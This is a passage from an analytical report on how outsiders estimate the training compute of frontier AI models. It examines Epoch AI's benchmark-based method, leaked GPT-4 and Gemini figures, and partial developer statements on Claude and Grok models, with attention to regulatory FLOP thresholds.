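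Strubell and her co-authors had also calculated that the search took about 32,600 chip-hours on Google's chips, which agrees with Google's later report of 200 chips running for 6.8 days. They made the error when they converted the search to P100 time, because the P100 timing was for the full-size model and the timing on Google's chips was for the small one.

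## How accurate are estimates inferred from benchmark scores?

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, according to the one test it has published. The test covered six models released within five months of each other, so it can't show how the error changes as developers learn to train more efficiently. Newer models need less compute for the same score, so the method should overestimate their training compute.

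### From scores to compute

Epoch AI describes the method in four steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the models to be estimated.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve of score against training compute, using only the models with known compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

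The curve is a sigmoid, an S-shape that starts flat, rises and flattens again near the top score. In its simplest form, it is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (log C − m)))

C is the training compute, m sets the compute at which a model scores 50%, and a is the steepness. Solving for compute gives:

log C = m + (1 ÷ a) × ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

A small difference in score changes the compute estimate more when scores rise slowly with compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing, so their scores are almost no help in estimating compute. Above that level, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points, according to Epoch AI. One point therefore corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in compute. GPT-4o's score has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6. Using many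 benchmarks reduces this random error.

Staff limited the fit to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. They first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone, then kept only models that scored higher than that curve for their compute. Older models needed more compute for the same score, so including them would have raised the estimates for newer ones. The models whose compute staff wanted to estimate, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

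In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 11 models from benchmark scores to compare Chinese and other developers, but kept the results out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most. Its later list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives figures for 25 models, seven of them based only on benchmark scores: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4.5 and two Claude models. The figures for Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra combine benchmark scores with other evidence.

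### The leave-one-out test

To test the method, Epoch AI removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves again and estimated the model's compute from its scores. It did this for four models separately, then removed the whole Llama 3 family at once:

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Signed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
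| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The mean error is a factor of 2.2 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). This is the arithmetic mean of the seven errors, with an estimate of half the true value counted as an error of 2. Five of the seven estimates are too high, and the geometric mean of the ratios of estimated to true value is 1.4.

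Seven rows are too few to show that the method generally overestimates compute. If estimates were equally likely to be high or low, five or more out of seven would be high 23% of the time. A 90% interval for the geometric mean runs from about 0.8 to 2.6, which includes 1, the value for no overall bias. Much of the apparent overestimation comes from DeepSeek-V2, and without it the geometric mean falls to 1.2. The interval for the size of the errors is also uncertain. Even if the seven rows were independent and typical, the next model would have a one-in-eight chance of a larger error than DeepSeek-V2's.

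The rows aren't fully independent, because Llama 3 405B appears twice. Its estimate rose from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when staff also removed the two smaller Llama models, even though its own scores hadn't changed. The filter should have lowered the estimate, because the remaining models were all more efficient than Llama 3 and would make its scores appear to require less compute. Perhaps too few large models were left to determine the upper part of the curves.

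The test used the operation count as the known compute for Llama 3 70B. Using the higher value from Epoch AI's database, 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, lowers the signed ratio from 3.2 to 2.5 and the mean error from 2.2 to 2.1, but leaves the geometric mean at 1.4.

These errors can put a model on the wrong side of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates for two of the five models below the threshold, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, were above it. Epoch AI's list includes seven models whose figures are based only on test scores. All seven would still be above the threshold if their estimates were 1.4 times too high, but only one would be if they were 4.6 times too high, as DeepSeek-V2's was.

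### Same score, different compute

DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both score 42% on GPQA Diamond, but Nemotron took 18 times as much compute to train. DeepSeek-V2 was unusually efficient for its time, and inferring compute from benchmark scores can't distinguish an efficient model from one trained with more compute.

Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B show the same problem within one company. Epoch AI records the same training compute for both, but they score 22% and 39% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Epoch AI would expect a 17-point gap from a tenfold increase in compute. The February and September 2024 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36% and 67%. If they share a base model, as the name suggests, a compute estimate depends heavily on which version's scores are used.

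Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

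If these differences are log-normal, an estimate based only on a model's MMLU-Pro score has a 90% interval of about a factor of 11 in either direction, even if the tracker knows how efficient the developer usually is. For MATH Level 5, where the gap was 186-fold, the factor is about 29. These factors are close to those for Epoch AI's Likely and Speculative ratings, respectively. Part of the spread comes from fine-tuned models, because Mertens and colleagues assigned each one the compute of its base model.

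Taking the median across benchmarks helps when a model is strong in one subject and weak in another, but it can't correct for a model that is efficient at everything. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was a median, and it was still 4.6 times too high.

### Why newer models look larger than they are

A curve fitted to the models of one year will overestimate later models if developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute. The size of the error depends on how quickly efficiency improves, and published estimates vary widely:

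- Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. All of it came before mid-2024.
- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with estimates from 1 to 50.
- The author of Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* put it at about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.
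- Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated a 16- to 60-fold fall each year from 2023 to 2025.

Scher's figures are the highest partly because he tracked the cheapest model to reach each score, so they overstate the improvement in a typical model. His results for individual score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because developers train newer models to do well on them and some test questions end up in the training data, and both would make newer models look larger than they are.

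The table shows how much too high an estimate would be if the unknown model came out 3, 6 or 12 months after the models used for the curve and was otherwise typical of its time:

| Yearly improvement | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (Mertens and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

The leave-one-out test couldn't detect this drift, because all six models came out between April and September 2024. For older models, the drift has the opposite effect and makes estimates too low. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, below Llama 3 70B's 38%, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about three times as much compute. The method may therefore have underestimated the compute used for GPT-4 Turbo, which came out five months before Llama 3.

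The estimate for GPT-4o depends heavily on how fast training methods are assumed to have improved. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, 1.77. By their formula, GPT-4o would have needed 2.7 times GPT-4's compute if training methods hadn't improved. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put GPT-4o at about 5.8 × 10²⁵. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the figure for GPT-4o would be about 7 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵, is between the two.

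Epoch AI said it did not estimate the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores because of the drift, since the model came out later than the others it had estimated this way. But it did use the method for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Gemini 2.0 Pro.

### Reasoning models

Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models generate long chains of reasoning before answering, so their scores depend on the compute they use during the test as well as on training. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis for a similar reason.

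Estimates inferred from benchmark scores could be far too high for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, 10 points more than Llama 3.1 405B. If 12 points correspond to a tenfold increase in training compute, o1-mini would have taken 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the estimate more than 26 times too high. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models matched the GPQA and MATH scores of ordinary models with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

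A curve fitted only to reasoning models could in principle avoid the problem. But fitting one would require reasoning models with known compute, and developers publish little about how much compute they use for reasoning training.

### Has the method changed since?

Epoch AI doesn't appear to have revised the method in 2026. The last entry in its documentation changelog is from July 2025, and no entry mentions a change to how staff infer compute from scores. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a new statistical model for its Capabilities Index in November 2026, which better estimates the index's uncertainty. The index combines benchmark scores using the approach of Ho and colleagues, but it measures capability rather than compute.

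The closest new work, Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), estimates parameter counts rather than training compute. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many about very obscure facts, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters, and better training methods shouldn't reduce the number of parameters it needs by much. Li fitted a line to 93 open models of known size and ran a leave-one-out test. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2. The median error for Epoch AI's seven rows was a factor of 1.9. Li found no significant drift over time.

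That makes the approach attractive for newer models, but it gives only a parameter count, and a tracker would still need the number of training tokens to calculate compute. For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that factual knowledge depends more on total parameters than on active ones. Training compute depends on the active ones, so a tracker that knew only the total could be off by a factor of 11 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, even if it knew the number of tokens.

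## How do estimates for closed models compare with leaked figures?

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2% less than the total that SemiAnalysis published in 2023 from unnamed sources. Epoch AI also relied on second-hand reports about OpenAI's chips, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the leaks covered the chips but not the total compute, and outside estimates range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

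### The GPT-4 leak

SemiAnalysis released its report on 10 July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources" and named none of them in the free introduction. The rest was for paying subscribers, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the details were on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin by the next day. Most people therefore know the figures from copies, which give the following for training:

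- about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days
- utilization of 32% to 36%
- a total of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An A100 has a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the capacity of the chips over 90 days was:

25,000 chips × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 7.8 million seconds = 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The capacity over 100 days was 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing the leaked total by these two capacities gives 35% and 32%, almost exactly the leaked range for utilization, so whoever compiled the figures probably calculated the utilization from the total.

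The total looks like an operation count. The leaked details describe GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with about 55 billion parameters for attention and 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. That makes 277 billion active parameters, which KDnuggets (2023) rounds to 280 billion. With the leaked 13 trillion training tokens, the count is:

6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP

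The leak therefore contains two sets of figures, one for the model and its data and one for the chips, that can be checked against each other. They are consistent, since they imply utilization of about a third, which is normal for a large mixture-of-experts model (DeepSeek-V3 reached 35% on the same 16-bit measure). Careless figures could easily have implied 5% or 120%. But the match is only weak evidence that the leak is accurate, because anyone inventing the numbers could have chosen them to fit.

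Some of the details in circulation are wrong or unclear. KDnuggets repeats a claim that generating one token takes about 560 teraFLOP, which is 1,000 times too high. Two operations for each of 280 billion parameters come to 0.56 teraFLOP. KDnuggets also mentions two epochs, or passes through the data. The leaked total makes sense only if the 13 trillion tokens already include the repeats, because otherwise a second pass through all the data would double the total to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

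SemiAnalysis's later *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lowered the number of A100s by a fifth, to about 20,000, but kept the total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 90 to 100 days. Utilization would then have to be 40–44%. The unchanged total is another sign that it came from counting operations.

The leaked total also seems to leave out some training. According to The Decoder, OpenAI fine-tuned the image-reading version of GPT-4 on about 2 trillion more tokens. With the same 277 billion active parameters, that would add 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15%, to the total.

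### Estimates from before the leak

Estimates made before the leak are a better test of what outsiders can work out for themselves. In early 2023, before GPT-4's release, a forum user simulated a training run on 2,000 to 15,000 A100s lasting one to six months, with each chip achieving 51% of its peak speed. The median result was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the leaked total. The estimate was low mainly because the simulated run was too small. Its median corresponds to 9.8 million chip-hours, while the leaked figures imply 54 to 60 million. A commenter pointed out that 15,000 chips might be too low an upper limit, because Microsoft had announced a 10,000-chip supercomputer for OpenAI in 2020.

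After the release, another forum user calculated GPT-4's compute from a bank's research note that put OpenAI's cluster at 25,000 A100s. The note was apparently about GPT-4's successor but implied that most of the same chips had trained GPT-4. The user assumed 90 days of training, a peak speed of 300 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilization:

25,000 chips × 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.5 × 7.8 million seconds = 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

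This estimate is 1.4 times the leaked total. It uses the same chips and number of days as the leak, so the gap comes from utilization. With 35% utilization instead of 50%, the calculation gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 90 days were also a guess. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. The forum user reasoned that GPT-3.5 had occupied the same machine until a few months before then. Someone else replied that GPT-3.5 was already available in March 2022, which left at least five months to train GPT-4. A five-month run at 35% utilization would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

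The leak didn't end this disagreement. *A Really Big Computer*, a post on George Hotz's blog, gives 25,000 A100s and about 90 days but a total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which again implies about 50% utilization. Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai, had shared rumours about GPT-4's size before SemiAnalysis did.

The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* in January 2022. The forecasters' median was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 0.6 times the leaked total, and the middle half of their probability lay between 4.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.9 × 10²⁵. The question stayed unresolved until October 2023, so some forecasters may have changed their answers after seeing the leak.

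### Is Epoch AI's figure independent of the leak?

Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on second-hand reports that gave only a rough idea of the hardware and training time. *Largest AI model (in terms of compute) in 2 years*, a 2023 forum post by a hardware engineer, lists the inputs as 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, two to six months and about 40% utilization. The midpoints, 17,500 chips and four months, give 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the published 2.1 × 10²⁵.

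The table compares the estimates with the leaked total. A signed ratio near 1 here means that an estimate agrees with the leak, but the estimate may still be inaccurate.

| Estimate | A100 chips | Time | Utilization | Total (FLOP) | Signed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum forecast, before release | 2,000–15,000 | 1–6 months | 51% | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 |
| Forum calculation, after release | 25,000 | 90 days | 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
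| Metaculus median | – | – | – | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.60 |
| geohot | 25,000 | about 90 days | about 50% (implied) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI | 10,000–25,000 | 2–6 months | about 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.98 |

Epoch AI's ranges for chip count and training time are much wider than SemiAnalysis's figures of 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days, so its staff either did the calculation before the leak or gave the leak limited weight. They also multiplied chips by time, whereas the leaked total was probably calculated from parameters and tokens. The agreement between the two totals is therefore some evidence that they are accurate.

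Luck still partly explains why the match is so close. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 is more than five times the bottom. If errors are log-normal and the range is well calibrated, an independent estimate would fall within about 2% of the true value only 4% of the time. A match that close is more likely if the two estimates share sources, which they could easily do. The figure of 25,000 chips at the top of Epoch AI's range appears in both the bank's note and the leak.

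Epoch AI's later work on GPT-4 matches the leaked hardware figures much more closely:

- Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives GPT-4's training time as 90 to 100 days, the same as the leak.
- The 57 million A100-hours that Morand and colleagues took from Epoch AI's data equal 25,000 chips running for 95 days.
- *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the purchase price of GPT-4's hardware at $800 million. By the paper's own method, an A100 with its share of servers and networking costs about $30,600, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips.

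Anyone who finds that these chip-hours agree with SemiAnalysis is therefore probably comparing the leak with itself.

Other people now use the leaked figures to measure computing capacity. Lee used the one for GPT-4 to calculate that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could do 23 training runs of that size a month. The low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 would give 59 runs a month, and the high end would give 11.

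### Rumours that may share a source

In June 2023, three weeks before the SemiAnalysis report, Hotz described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software, replied that he "might have heard the same" and that people shared such information privately but did not want to say it openly. The Decoder treated the SemiAnalysis report as confirming most of what people like Hotz had already shared. But if the report and the earlier accounts came from the same few insiders, the report was not independent confirmation.

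The two accounts give similar parameter totals for GPT-4, 1.76 trillion and about 1.8 trillion, but differ on how the parameters are divided among experts. If two of Hotz's eight experts processed each token, GPT-4 would have 440 billion active parameters, and training on 13 trillion tokens would take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.6 times the leaked compute figure.

In 2024 Nvidia used a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example in its presentations. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI trained on, so it could have known GPT-4's size, but it could also have taken the number from the press, which had been reporting it for months. A parameter total alone doesn't determine training compute. Training on 13 trillion tokens would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if all 1.8 trillion parameters were active for every token, and less if only some were.

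### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on its own TPUv4 chips. It disclosed that the chips were in groups of 4,096 across several data centres, but not how many groups it used or for how long. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's test scores and what was known about the hardware.

SemiAnalysis suggested that Google could have used 14 groups, or about 57,000 chips, for Gemini Ultra. The technology news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 chips for Gemini, but this may be more than Google used for Ultra because Gemini also included smaller models.

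A forum commenter who worked through Epoch AI's notebook calculated monthly compute from these numbers. A TPUv4 can do 275 teraFLOP/s, so at 40% utilization 57,000 of them produce 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month and 77,000 produce 2.2 × 10²⁵. Each extra month of training therefore adds about as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. None of the leaks included the length of the training run.

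The commenter also found that the notebook's text gave the training time as three to six months, while its code used one to six. Changing the code to three to six months raised its estimate from hardware alone from 6 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about the expected increase, since the geometric mean of the range's endpoints rises from 2.4 to 4.2 months. Outsiders cannot tell whether the text or the code was wrong.

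Epoch AI also assumed utilization of 40% to 60%, which the commenter thought was too high. Assuming 30% to 50% instead would lower the hardware estimate by about a fifth, partly offsetting the effect of a longer run.

| Estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra | FLOP | Epoch AI's figure divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, published | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Hardware part of the notebook, as coded | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.83 |
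| SemiAnalysis, read from a chart | 7 × 10²⁵ | 0.71 |
| Forum commenter's best estimate | 8 × 10²⁵ | 0.63 |
| Hardware part, with 3–6 months | 1 × 10²⁶ | 0.50 |

Epoch AI's published figure is the lowest of the five. It is below the notebook's hardware estimate, so the test scores must have lowered it. The commenter added that, according to the background text of a Metaculus question, Epoch AI had estimated 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the model in February 2024. If that is right, Epoch AI has since cut its estimate almost in half.

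None of the other rows is a leaked total, so the ratios don't show that Epoch AI's estimate is too low. The rival estimates also aren't independent of one another. The commenter got 8 × 10²⁵ by inferring about four months of training from the SemiAnalysis total, then applying that duration to The Information's chip count.

One figure in the SemiAnalysis chart can be checked against a later disclosure. Patel and Nishball published the chart in June 2024, and it put Meta's unreleased Llama 3 405B at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A month later Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the chart's figure was 1.3 times Meta's. This is only one model, but it suggests that the chart is no more precise than a careful estimate. Dividing the chart's figure for Gemini Ultra by 1.3 gives 5.4 × 10²⁵, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

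All five estimates are well above the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is right at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that American state laws later adopted.

### PaLM 2

Google's PaLM 2, released in May 2023, has a better-sourced leak. Google published neither its size nor the amount of training data, but CNBC reported from internal documents that it had 340 billion parameters and that Google had trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens. This is enough for an operation count:

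6 × 340 billion × 3.6 trillion = 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Google described the largest PaLM 2 model as significantly smaller than the original PaLM but trained with more compute. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the leaked figures are consistent with both statements. This is only a partial check, because many other figures would also be consistent, including any token count above about 1.2 trillion for a model with 340 billion parameters.

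PaLM 2's absence from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is consistent with the leaked figures CNBC reported. With 340 billion parameters, the model would have needed 4.9 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. But the leak can't be used to check a tracker's accuracy, because the tracker would get its total by multiplying CNBC's parameter and token counts.

The count doesn't depend on guesses about chips, training time or utilization, so it is more precise than any estimate for Gemini Ultra. It is still uncertain whether the documents described the released model, and whether the 3.6 trillion tokens include repeated passes through the data.

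### Leaks about newer models

No leak about a model from 2025 or 2026 appears to be as detailed as the GPT-4 report. Public information now mostly describes a company's chips and data centres rather than a single training run, as with SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek. The similar number in reports about Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was partly guesswork. Epoch AI had to estimate the size of GPT-4.5's cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona.

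*Where have the really big AI models gone*, a 2025 Transformer article, reported that some people thought xAI might have completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The article called this dubious because other estimates were closer to 10²⁶, and it named neither the model nor the source of the claim. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and that he didn't expect a new one until 2027. Outsiders can't test the xAI claim as they can the GPT-4 leak, because they don't know what chips, time or tokens the xAI figure is based on.

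The same article still used the leaked figure of 25,000 A100s to explain how much hardware larger models need. It estimated that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would take 800,000 H100s, each about three times as fast as an A100. If SemiAnalysis's later count of 20,000 A100s is right, the same calculation gives about 670,000 H100s.

### How much weight can a leak bear?

Leaks are useful mainly because they supply numbers that outsiders can't work out, especially the amount of training data. Outsiders couldn't have worked out the leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4 from chip counts, satellite images or test scores. If the leaked parameter and token counts are accurate, the pre-training compute calculated from them is accurate to within roughly 10%, far better than a Speculative rating suggests.

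Even a partly accurate leak can rule out extreme values. If OpenAI ran 25,000 A100s for 100 days, GPT-4's training can't have taken more than 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the most those chips could perform in that time. It is also unlikely to have taken as little as PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since the chips would then have averaged only 4% of their peak speed.

The reliability of a leaked figure depends on its source, however many outlets repeat it. The Decoder, KDnuggets and Transformer all repeat SemiAnalysis's account of GPT-4, so they count as one piece of evidence. Internal documents are better evidence than unnamed people, who may misremember a figure or pass on someone else's, but a document can describe a plan or an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's silence isn't evidence for or against the leak, because the company also declined to discuss GPT-4's size before the leak.

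Leaked figures are also vague about what they cover. It is unclear whether the 90 to 100 days in the GPT-4 leak include failed attempts or post-training, and the compute total seems to cover only pre-training on 13 trillion tokens. If OpenAI later disclosed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the finished model, that would not prove the leak wrong, because the disclosed figure could include work that the leaked one leaves out.

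The signed ratio of 0.98 for GPT-4 isn't comparable to Epoch AI's ratios for models with a disclosed total, because it measures only how closely two accounts from outside OpenAI agree. If OpenAI published a total, a ratio calculated from that total would measure Epoch AI's accuracy.

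## What can be checked when a developer makes only a partial statement?

A developer's remark about a model's cost, the number of chips used or how the model compares with an earlier one gives a range for training compute, with the upper end usually two to ten times the lower. Such a range can show that an estimate is badly wrong, but it rarely helps in choosing between two careful estimates. The clearest conflict is over GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI's remarks and the hardware evidence point to three or four times the training compute that Epoch AI lists.

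### "A few tens of millions of dollars"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and the company later described Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost the same words. Converting such a remark into FLOP takes the same steps as for Mistral Large, except that here even the sum of money is vague. With $40 million, a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

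$40 million ÷ $2 per H100-hour = 20 million H100-hours

20 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 = 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Budget of $20 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Budget of $80 million | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Price of $4 an hour | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Price of $1.50 an hour | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilization of 30% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
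| Utilization of 50% | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit numbers | 5.7 × 10²⁵ |

Each of these changes moves the result by at most a factor of 2, but several of the assumptions could be wrong in the same direction. A forum commenter calculated a low and a high estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A budget of $40 million, $4 per GPU-hour, 30% utilization and 16-bit numbers give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A budget of $80 million, $2 per GPU-hour, 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers give 1.4 × 10²⁶, which the commenter rounded to 10²⁶. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost the same, and its best guess of 3.4 × 10²⁵ is close to the geometric mean of the range's two ends.

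The low end of the range depends on how many tens of millions of dollars count as "a few". Assuming $30 million instead of $40 million lowers the commenter's low estimate to 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The cost remark therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that the two Sonnet models are above the threshold.

Amodei also wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". This rules out a larger teacher model, so there is no question, as there is with Gemini 1.5 Flash, about whether to include the teacher's training compute.

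Epoch AI estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores, so Amodei's remark about the model's cost is separate evidence. At $2 per GPU-hour, 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers, that compute would cost about $51 million, which fits his remark. But any figure between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would also fit, so the remark can only reveal an error of a factor of 3 or more.

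According to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, Anthropic also told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", though future models would be much bigger. Mollick added this in a note to an article on the model, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the note.

This adds little to the cost remark, which already suggests less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 an hour, 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $140 million, which is more than "a few tens of millions". The cost falls to $56 million only with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. Also, "a 10^26 FLOP model" could mean a model above that exact threshold or one of roughly that size. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* took the note as confirmation that Anthropic's next models would use about ten times the compute, but the note gives only the phrase "much bigger", with no figure.

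### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave even less to work with for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Epoch AI built its estimate as a chain:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, at 5.0 × 10²⁵.
3. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models and so probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

The listed figure, 1.5 × 10²⁶, is well above the geometric mean of that last range, 1.0 × 10²⁶. The difference matters because the American thresholds are at 10²⁶. A developer's remark supports only the start of the inference, and the later steps rest on how Anthropic names its models and how it might have scaled them.

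Epoch AI adds that Opus 4 could be comparable in scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. On the same list, GPT-4.5 is at 6.4 × 10²⁵ and Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10²⁶, about seven times as much, so the comparison hardly narrows the range.

### "Ten times Grok 2"

A comparison with another model is only as reliable as the figure for that model. For Grok 2, the list gives 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, estimated from training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. The figure is plausible, since 8,000 H100s at 40% utilization would take 110 days to perform that many operations, and Musk said the number of chips was just under 8,000.

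For Grok 3, Musk's claim, as Tom's Hardware reported it, was that pre-training took ten times the compute of Grok 2 on 100,000 H100s. R&D World reported two other figures. It put the model's consumption at around 200 million GPU-hours (a GPU being the kind of chip that an H100 is), and xAI's new Colossus supercomputer at ten times the power of its predecessor, or closer to 15 times according to Musk. The results depend on which claim one uses:

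| Basis for Grok 3 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 × Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 15 × Grok 2 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 200 million GPU-hours, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 200 million GPU-hours, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's figure | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

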